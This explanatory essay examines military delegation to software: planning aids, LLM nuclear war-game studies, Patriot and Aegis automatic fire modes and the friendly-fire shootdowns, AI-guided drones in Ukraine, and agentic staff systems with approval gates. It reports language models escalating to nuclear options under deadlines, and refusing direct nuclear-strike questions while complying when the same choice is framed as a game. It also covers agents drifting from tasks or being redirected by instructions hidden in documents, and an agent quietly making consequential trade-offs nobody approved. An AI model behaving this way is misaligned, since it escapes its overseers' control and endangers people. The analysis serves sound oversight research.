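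Shared faults also make a long list misleading. Reading 20 plans gives little protection against error if all 20 assume the same wrong position for an enemy radar. Many of the plans may also be near-copies. If 280 of the 300 plans for the bridge are air strikes that differ by a few minutes or kilometres, the top ten may all be such strikes. The software can group similar plans and show the best of each group, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

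Constraints are harder to supervise than weights because a plan that breaks a constraint usually disappears from the list, whereas a plan with a poor score only ranks lower. If someone enters a 40-kilometre safety zone around an air-defence site as 400, the system may remove every air strike, and the officer will see a normal-looking list of rocket attacks.

Criteria also favour whatever the staff can count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how American forces measured progress in Vietnam by enemy body counts. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the measure effective. Numbers can still be useful in planning, and Gallitelli cites an analysis of 752 battles that supports the use of force ratios and casualty estimates. But morale, surprise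 and the attitude of the townspeople near the bridge are difficult to score, and leaving them out of a formula has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero.

Even good criteria cannot establish that a plan is wise. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that people can in principle check whether a vehicle's label is correct, but nobody can know in advance whether a plan is good. The outcome does not show this either, since a failed plan may have been the best one available. "Viable" in the DASH results is best read to mean that forces could carry out the plan, which leaves open whether they should.

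Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, recommends keeping the uses of AI narrow for now. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he thinks operators can then still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. This is sensible, but it limits what Mucheberger valued, a list containing things he would not have thought of.

### Supplies, air schedules and parcels

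Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software like Maven could do as much for ammunition supply and air planning as it has for artillery targeting. American air planning runs on a 72-hour cycle, so aircraft strike a planned target three or four days after headquarters issue their guidance. The target list closes 36 hours before the day of the attacks. Adding a target after that means moving aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers, and each move affects other missions.

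Scheduling a limited number of aircraft to carry weapons from bases to targets resembles the delivery problems that companies such as FedEx and UPS solve every day. Software could produce a schedule in minutes. With review and corrections, the work might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose the weapon for each target, and would leave that choice to experienced people. DASH 2, however, automated much of this task and reported accuracy on a par with people. The infrared example favours the more cautious view. A program can prove that a schedule never books one aircraft twice, but whether a weapon suits a target may depend on information that nobody has entered.

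The parcel comparison has limits. Nobody shoots at the vans, and a company soon hears from the customer if a parcel goes astray.

The main obstacle, in their view, is data about a force's own units. Much of it is kept in local spreadsheets and slides, and the Army's reports on ammunition stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. In one of their examples, a mission needs four missiles of a certain type. A squadron has two free pilots and two aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles, but the pilots' qualifications are recorded only in the squadron's files, so the software cannot determine whether the plan is possible unless somebody asks the squadron.

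Ammunition supply looks like a better place to start than air strikes. Maven could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to approve, and the staff would usually discover an error when a battery received the wrong shells. People could die if this happened in a battle, but the staff would find out quickly and could correct the software. An error in an air strike may be discovered only after it has killed people, as happened at the school in Minab.

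### Language models in war games

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such promises would still allow a language model to draft the options, so researchers have tested what models recommend in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

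Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. A staff that tests a planning aid in exercises without deadlines could therefore be surprised by its advice when a prompt includes one.

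These were contests that one side had to win, and 86 per cent ended in a knockout. A model that refuses to concede in such a game might advise a real government differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses even more one-sided rules, in which only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons and launching them wins the game outright. Its main finding is that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The rules cannot explain this difference, because the game was the same in both languages. Several of the nine models also refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Refusals in a simple safety test therefore offer little protection once military staff put the question into a planning template.

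In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used real countries and many more questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers, and most of these were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the scenario included extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Giving different countries different advice may be strategically reasonable, but the test could not show whether it was.

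All five runs gave the same answer on 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and at least four did on 67 per cent. A model that gave its preferred answer to each question 85 per cent of the time would give the same answer in all five runs on about as many questions, 44 per cent, but in at least four runs on 84 per cent. The answers must therefore be steady on some questions and erratic on others, and an officer who asks once cannot tell which kind of question they have asked.

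The test is itself an example of framing, because the models had to choose from fixed options, which can leave out answers they would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues therefore repeated some questions with "None of the above" added.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites crisis simulations as a sign that language models may become important in military planning. The results support a more limited conclusion, that models can produce coherent strategic reasoning but their advice depends on deadlines, language and wording more than a commander would accept from a staff officer. It is less certain whether models escalate more than people, because people did not play Payne's games or answer the benchmark's questions. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the two in a simulated US-China crisis and found that models could be more aggressive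 than national-security experts. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are out of date.

### Before the commander approves a plan

The commander still supplies the intent, which can state both what must happen and what must remain true afterwards. An order such as "Stop supplies crossing before dawn, and leave the bridge fit for our own lorries next week" rules out most of the bad plans in the example. With a language model, the staff can submit the same intent several times, reword it and remove the deadline to see whether the recommendation changes. If it changes from blocking a road to bombing a town, the staff should not rely on any single answer.

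The staff can also inspect the constraints and weights. A useful screen would show how many plans each constraint removed, which would immediately expose the 400-kilometre safety zone. It would also let an officer change λ from 1 to 3 and see whether the air strike still ranks first. If a small change reverses the order, the software's ranking means little and the commander has a real choice to make between the plans.

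The best protection against the software's framing is for staff to make a plan before they see its list. Going by DASH, a crew would need 16 to 19 minutes to produce a few plans. There is time for that with a bridge when dawn is hours away, but not with a launcher that will leave in ten minutes. The human plan may well be worse than the software's, but comparing them is still useful. If nothing like the human plan appears among the 300, either the software rejected it for a reason the staff missed, or the staff knows something that is not in the data. Making their own plans also keeps the staff's planning skills in use.

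Finally, the people who will carry out the plan can rehearse it while an officer plays the enemy and tries to make it fail. A second simulation is less helpful if it comes from the same developer, because it may also leave out clouds. Rehearsal takes time, but the staff can use the minutes the software saved to look for faults in the plan, unless the commander uses them to attack sooner.

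## Letting the system decide whether to engage

When a missile is approaching a warship, the commander has no time to compare or rehearse plans. They can instead decide beforehand what the ship should shoot at and leave the system to recognise those targets when they appear. The software then decides whether to fire and fires the weapon itself, so this delegation covers the high levels of stage 3 and all of stage 4.

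### Deciding before the target appears

Suppose a captain expects an attack overnight and sets the ship's combat system to fire without further approval between midnight and two o'clock. The system will fire at any object within 30 kilometres, outside a corridor for friendly aircraft, that flies low, heads for the ship, exceeds 250 metres per second and does not answer a request to identify itself. At 00:40 the radar picks up an object that meets every condition, and the ship fires. The captain, who may be asleep, decided in advance to attack objects of this description but did not decide to attack this particular one.

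*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for manuals on ships' combat systems, uses the term "doctrine" for such instructions, which people enter by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. "Pre-set rules" is a clearer term, since doctrine usually means the written principles by which a force fights.

Under the same rules, the person on watch may have to approve an attack (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), may be able to veto it (level 6), or may have no role when it happens (level 7 and above). With no human role, the rules are the only control, and a mistake in them takes effect at once. A short time limit can effectively remove the veto, because an officer with three seconds to object may not have finished reading the screen.

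### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

Air defence forces have decades of experience with pre-set rules. The US Army has used Patriot since the early 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator vetoes it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight, as Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.

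A Patriot operator sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system exchanges coded signals with aircraft to identify friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should answer automatically, so silence may mean an enemy, but it may also mean a friend with a broken transmitter. An icon for a hostile missile is advice to the operator in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system launches an interceptor unless someone steps in.

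The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to work through each step. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence one step of an engagement without taking over the whole of it.

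Aegis, which the US Navy and several allies use on warships, can follow more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Its specification provides for manual, semi-automatic and automatic pairing of threats with weapons, so a crew might choose the weapon, accept the system's proposal or leave the choice to the software. In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that crews decide how far to trust it. He described operators using "command by negation", meaning that they can veto the system's choices. The screen can show them probabilities or the reasons for those choices. But he also said there was "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". If so, few operators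 will have time to read the reasons. Lockheed Martin has an interest in selling automation, though simple arithmetic partly supports him.

### How much time remains for a person

The time left for human judgement is roughly

human time = distance at detection / missile speed − classification time − interceptor's flight time

Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, the system needs 20 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it.

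| Missile speed | Time until it arrives | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 100 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 400 m/s | 75 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 500 m/s | 60 seconds | none |
| 900 m/s | 33 seconds | none |

Removing the person would not save the ship from a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, because classification and the interceptor's flight alone take 60 seconds. The defenders need better equipment first. If classification took 3 seconds and the flight 25, five seconds would remain, and automatic fire could make the difference between a hit and a miss. A radar aircraft that spotted the same missile at 90 kilometres would also help by restoring the full 100 seconds, including the 40 for a person.

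Even in the first row, if the officer uses all 40 seconds and the interceptor misses, there is no time to fire a second one. Firing at once leaves exactly enough time for a second shot. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has ten seconds for each. Hawley criticizes how the Army used automatic mode, but he thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires it.

A veto can give people more time than an approval requirement does. An officer who must approve an interceptor launch has to finish checking beforehand, while one who can abort the interceptor in flight can keep checking after launch. The extra seconds help only if new information arrives during them and someone is looking for it.

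### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing a missile coming straight at them, classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, following the rules of engagement for self-defence.

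The symbol was wrong because the pre-set criteria were very broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's path matched them as the aircraft began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

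The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had waited to fire. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained its crews to engage early. Watching the screen more closely would have done little to save the aircraft, because the symbol and the lack of an IFF response both indicated an enemy.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They ordered launchers into standby while leaving the system in automatic mode, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched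 for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

Under the standby order, an ordinary preparation became an approval to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight. It would be fairer to criticize commanders for improvising a safeguard whose effect depended on a setting at another unit.

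The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The board also found that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The two mistaken engagements amounted to only about one in 20,000 sorties, yet they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by US units. As with object detectors, even a low error rate can produce a large share of false targets when friends vastly outnumber enemies. To bring that share down to 1 per cent with nine real missiles, Patriot could have engaged only one friendly sortie in about 450,000.

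### From operator to supervisor

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how Patriot crews had come to trust the system so completely. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the causes of that trust back over two decades.

Patriot's designers automated whatever they could without working out which tasks would remain for the crew or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully correct this, and training courses did not include the warnings. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, units learned to trust it "without question". Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an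 Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at following everything else in the air.

Meanwhile, crews who had once tracked targets and fired at them now mostly watched a computer do it, and had to recognise the rare moment when it was wrong. The general described the problem as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

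Hawley warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry also criticised the training and the firing doctrine, and the Defense Science Board found the operating protocol largely automatic and poorly suited to the conditions. The three accounts differ more over the remedy. The board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley's team recommended something similar in 2004, along with better-trained crews. By 2017, however, he doubted that anyone could reliably supervise such a system and was no longer sure what adequate training would be. He also wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

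The Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training much. After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask for permission, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

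### When people overrule or replace the machine's picture

In July 1988 the American Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of harm from algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound machine advice. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. This may overstate what Aegis did. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew still had to read the data correctly and draw the right conclusion from it.

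The operators in Kuwait shot down the Tornado and killed its crew because they accepted a false classification. On the Vincennes, the airliner's passengers died because operators disregarded accurate data. Both groups needed a way to tell when the system was right, because telling them to trust it less might have helped in Kuwait but would have been bad advice on the Vincennes.

In a more recent case, the crew of an Aegis ship had little reliable information from its systems. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on their carrier. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected and survived, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on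 USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists what had gone wrong. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

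The captain decided to fire, and the investigation found that decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. It also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. The group's legal adviser was one of the first people on the carrier's side to notice, seeing friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A call of "Stop shooting at us" followed. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which also affected other ships.

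Human approval was therefore no safeguard on the Gettysburg, because the captain had no better information than the software. Such mistakes can also happen without an automated system. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting down three American F-15s lost over Kuwait in March 2026.

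### Can limits set beforehand be enough?

Arguably, the best time to exercise control is before the attack. A captain who sets rules in the afternoon can consult a lawyer, look up flight schedules and test the rules against recorded tracks. An officer with 40 seconds can do none of this and may misread the screen, as happened on the Vincennes. Software also applies a rule the same way at any hour. On this view, a person who chooses the area, the period, the target type and the conditions for firing has already made the decision that matters. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, likewise calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot.

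The argument for letting the system decide is strong in a case like Safeguard. In a nuclear war, almost anything approaching through the edge of space would have been an enemy warhead, and failing to stop it would have been catastrophic. Under such conditions, a simple rule leads to few mistakes, and those mistakes do less harm than hesitation would.

The objection is that nobody can foresee every situation in which an object will meet the conditions. Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it handles ambiguous or unusual cases unreliably. The people who wrote the criteria for anti-radiation missiles did not have in mind a Tornado with a silent IFF, descending towards its base near a battery that lacked the right codes. The danger came from the combination of these circumstances, each of which was fairly ordinary.

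Defenders of prior limits can reply that the limits in 2003 were bad. The British inquiry gives them some support, since tighter criteria based on Iraq's actual weapons might well have spared the Tornado. But tighter criteria also let more real missiles through, especially types that intelligence has overlooked. A rule that would have prevented one disaster can also permit another. For example, a rule allowing fire only at descending aircraft, applied to the ship's own data, would have protected Flight 655, which was climbing, but not the Tornado.

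Better criteria for the target type would not have saved the F/A-18 either, because the system applied them to a missile that did not exist. Limits on area and time protect better against false data because they work even when the classification is wrong. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Keeping periods of automatic fire short also reduces the exposure. If the 41,000 sorties lasted four hours on average, about 230 coalition aircraft were in the air at any moment. Ten minutes of automatic fire during a missile raid would have put at most about 230 aircraft at risk, and far fewer near any one battery, whereas a month of it put every sortie at risk. Such short periods work only if someone detects the enemy launch early enough to switch the mode on.

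Limits set in advance are a reasonable form of control when friendly forces and civilians are absent or easy to tell from the enemy, the system fires automatically for only a short period, and the people who set the limits learn quickly when conditions change. They are much weaker over a busy airfield, where someone has to keep checking the limits against what is flying. That person needs the authority to suspend automatic fire and a source of information other than the display, which may be wrong.

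### Nuclear warning and release

Hawley and colleagues cite launching nuclear missiles as a task that designers must leave to people, and call a computer launch without human consent totally unacceptable. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) write that most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep the launch decision in human hands, but have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, recognise preparations for a launch or select possible responses.

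The usual argument for AI in early warning is that it would give leaders more time, since a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone has to check the AI's warning, because high average accuracy in tests does not show whether a particular alarm is false. If software cut the assessment of sensor data from six minutes to one but the check took seven, leaders would have two minutes less than before. Opaque software makes checking slower, and an AI system may also make errors that no human analyst would.

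The rarity of real attacks makes the problem worse. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years, a system that never misses one but raises a false alarm every ten years would raise 100 false alarms for each true one, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. AI can still be useful for warning. Software that helps analysts rule out a false alarm faster would give leaders more time without requiring them to trust a new source, and a second, independent sensor could do the same.

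A promise to keep humans in control does not specify how much time a leader must have to decide, what evidence must be available besides the software's assessment, or whether a leader may approve a response before an attack occurs. It may also be unclear whether the promise covers defensive weapons. Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and once someone authorized engagement, the computer largely controlled the battle. A government could let software aim nuclear interceptors in this way and still say that a human had decided to use them.

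## Carrying out an action that a human has chosen

With some systems, a person picks the particular target or goal and leaves the machine to reach it, whereas a captain who sets firing rules approves a description and leaves the software to find objects that fit it. A pilot might mark a lorry and let the drone fly the last kilometre alone, or an officer might order shells delivered to a battery and let software plan the route. The machine takes over stage 4, but in principle the person still makes the choice in stage 3. The machine also makes many smaller choices on the way, which the person can correct only while in contact with it.

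### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots fly small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian troops protect valuable vehicles with jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone flown by hand often loses contact with its pilot just before it reaches the target. With terminal guidance, a computer on the drone steers it for the last stretch.

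*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, a widely used drone system. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, flies to the area and searches for a target on the screen. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot switches on the lock, and the drone's computer takes over the flying. While the radio link holds, the pilot can still adjust the path slightly, for example towards the thinnest armour of a tank. When the link fails, the drone continues alone until it hits. It will usually reach the tank but may miss the thinnest armour.

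The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes such an attack near the occupied village of Borysivka. Jamming had already defeated two attempts to hit a warehouse where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. Another pilot, Lipa, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator checked the camera image and a digital map and agreed they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived. It lost contact on the way down and hit an outer wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

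The drone does not always attack exactly what the pilot marked. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) cites a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who said developers had trained his guidance system on motorcycles, cars and similar objects. If he marks a point near a car during the approach, the system moves the aim to the car by itself. This helps when the mark is slightly off, but it could also direct the drone to an ambulance parked beside the intended lorry.

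### When the pilot can last intervene

After the lock, the pilot can stop the attack until the radio link fails. From then on, the drone flies unsupervised for

time = distance to the target when the link fails / speed

Small attack drones reach about 70 miles an hour, or 31 metres per second. The table uses this speed for the drone and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second for a pedestrian.

| Where the link fails | Time until impact | How far a pedestrian walks meanwhile |
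|---|---|---|
| 300 m away, at the edge of a vehicle's jammer | 10 seconds | 13 m |
| 1,000 m away, behind a hill | 32 seconds | 45 m |
| 2,000 m away, just after the lock | 64 seconds | 90 m |

The last row reflects recent progress. Early versions of Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could lock on to a target from 400 metres, about 13 seconds before impact. By summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres. Pilots can now hand over control well outside the jammed area, but they have to identify the target from five times as far away, and the situation has more time to change before the drone arrives.

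Even when the link to the drone works, the pilot may not have time to abort. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, and the drone travels more than 90 metres in three seconds. In a NORDA test that The New York Times watched, the pilot repeatedly took back control just before the drone reached a moving car's windscreen. A pilot at the front could not count on doing the same, because the test pilot was sitting nearby in daylight and the drone had a clear view of a single car in open fields.

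Once the pilot has lost contact, a change in the scene affects the attack only if it disturbs the tracking, because the software follows a patch of the image. If the lorry stops beside a bus queue, or the soldiers around it raise their hands, the drone still hits the lorry. If another vehicle passes in front, the tracker might follow that one instead.

Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, so a period without control is not new. But a shell lands where the gunners aimed it, while a drone locked onto a target follows it. If the target is a lorry that turns into a school yard, the drone hits it there, whereas a shell would have hit the empty road.

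With some drones, people can intervene only before launch. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine had previously found similar wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, so nobody could have called those drones back. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians, which makes its equipment harder to confirm. If such a drone also picks its own target, it belongs with the systems that decide whether to engage.

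### Use and hit rates in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described AI drones as a technology in development. Use then grew quickly, and NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year, though drones under full human control remained far more common. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that AI guidance spread first among short-range drones in 2025 and then, in 2026, among fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes well behind the front.

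The best-known of these fixed-wing drones is the Hornet, from the same venture as the Bumblebee. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 mid-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. The two figures cover different months and targets, and analysts can count only strikes that leave public evidence, so dividing one by the other would not give a hit rate.

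The most useful estimate comes from CSIS, whose interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. This fits their statement that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. But skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it, so their success rate comes closer to doubling. The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet advertises a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent, and a Russian Telegram channel puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Both figures may be inflated, because the manufacturer wants to sell drones and Russian bloggers who want better jammers have reason to stress the threat.

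None of these sources gives the number of flights behind its percentage or states whether it counts from launch or from a later stage. If 100 drones take off, 60 get close enough to lock onto a target and 45 hit, the hit rate is 75 per cent of locks but 45 per cent of launches. A pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* called the technology "raw" and said it coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. Technicians told The New York Times in 2025 that AI-guided weapons tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Terminal guidance quite likely helps a great deal against jamming and much less, or not at all, where a skilled operator has a clear signal.

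A hit also means only that the drone reached the marked object. Suppose pilots mark the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 attacks. Drones with a 15 per cent hit rate would hit three of those 20 objects, and drones with a 75 per cent hit rate would hit 15. The share of hits that are mistakes is the same in both cases, but the higher hit rate leads to more victims unless the force flies fewer missions.

It is also uncertain how much of the choice Hornet pilots keep. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told FRANCE 24 that the drone can select a Russian lorry or armoured vehicle without a link to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI remains unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment. If Barros is right, the pilot of a jammed Hornet has chosen an area and a type of target, and the last human decision may come many kilometres before impact.

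### Flying, supplying and watching

Other systems automate the journey and leave the attack to people. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which strikes oil refineries deep inside Russia, follows a planned route. Such routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. CSIS found that the drone flies parts of the route by itself, but its final approach is mainly manual. With the Ukrainian system Pasika, one pilot can have dozens of drones take off, fly to a point and hover there, according to The New York Times. Other pilots can then take over individual drones to attack. In both cases, a person sees the target until the end if the link to the drone holds, but may know little about the journey.

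Drones that cannot use satellite navigation compare the roads, rivers and terrain below them with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) explains. An error in this matching could take a drone to the wrong place even if its target recognition works normally, and a supervisor who receives no position reports would not notice.

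Delegating supply deliveries and surveillance usually carries less immediate risk. Some Ukrainian units deliver blood to front-line bunkers by drone, and a failed delivery can be repeated if there is time. But choosing where to point sensors affects what everyone else knows. An officer may order software to watch a bridge and not learn that the software moved the only available drone away from a village to do so.

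### Software agents and the approval gate

Military staffs can increasingly delegate their work in the same way. A software agent, usually built around a language model, plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a database query, and uses the result to plan the next. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for the Brazilian armed forces. The design is a concept without a prototype, so it can show what engineers consider prudent but not what works.

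In the design, a coordinating agent splits an officer's request into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. Permissions depend on the type of work.

| Type of work | What the agent may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Combine non-sensitive data on supplies, money and maintenance, and write reports | Any change to operational systems |
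| Strategic | Analyse intelligence and produce scenarios | All decisions |
| Operational | Connect information from across the theatre and propose courses of action | The commander's approval |
| Tactical | Read live sensor data, raise alerts and make suggestions | Any action that affects weapons |

Any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems stops at an approval gate until a person agrees to it. The agents cannot carry out attacks. They must show the evidence behind each recommendation, and the system logs every instruction and its source. It also flags "task drift", when an agent's actions have moved away from its assigned objective.

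Braga and colleagues propose measuring how long people take to approve a recommendation and how often they overrule one. Both measures are useful. If officers approve 200 recommendations in a row, spending four seconds on each, the approval step probably adds little except delay.

They also warn that agents become less reliable over long sequences of actions because errors build up. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. An officer who checks only the final recommendation may miss a mistake made 40 steps earlier. An enemy can also interfere deliberately by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads.

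### Decisions that nobody took

An approval gate can fail even when every step is correct and permitted. Suppose an agent has wider permissions than the Brazilian design allows, and an officer tells it to keep a northern brigade supplied over the weekend. The agent reserves six lorries, postpones two routine deliveries, chooses the safest road and assigns a drone to watch it. Each action is within its permissions and easy to reverse. But by Saturday evening, a field hospital in the east has no lorry, and nobody is watching the eastern road. No officer decided to give up the hospital's supplies, and the log contains no such decision.

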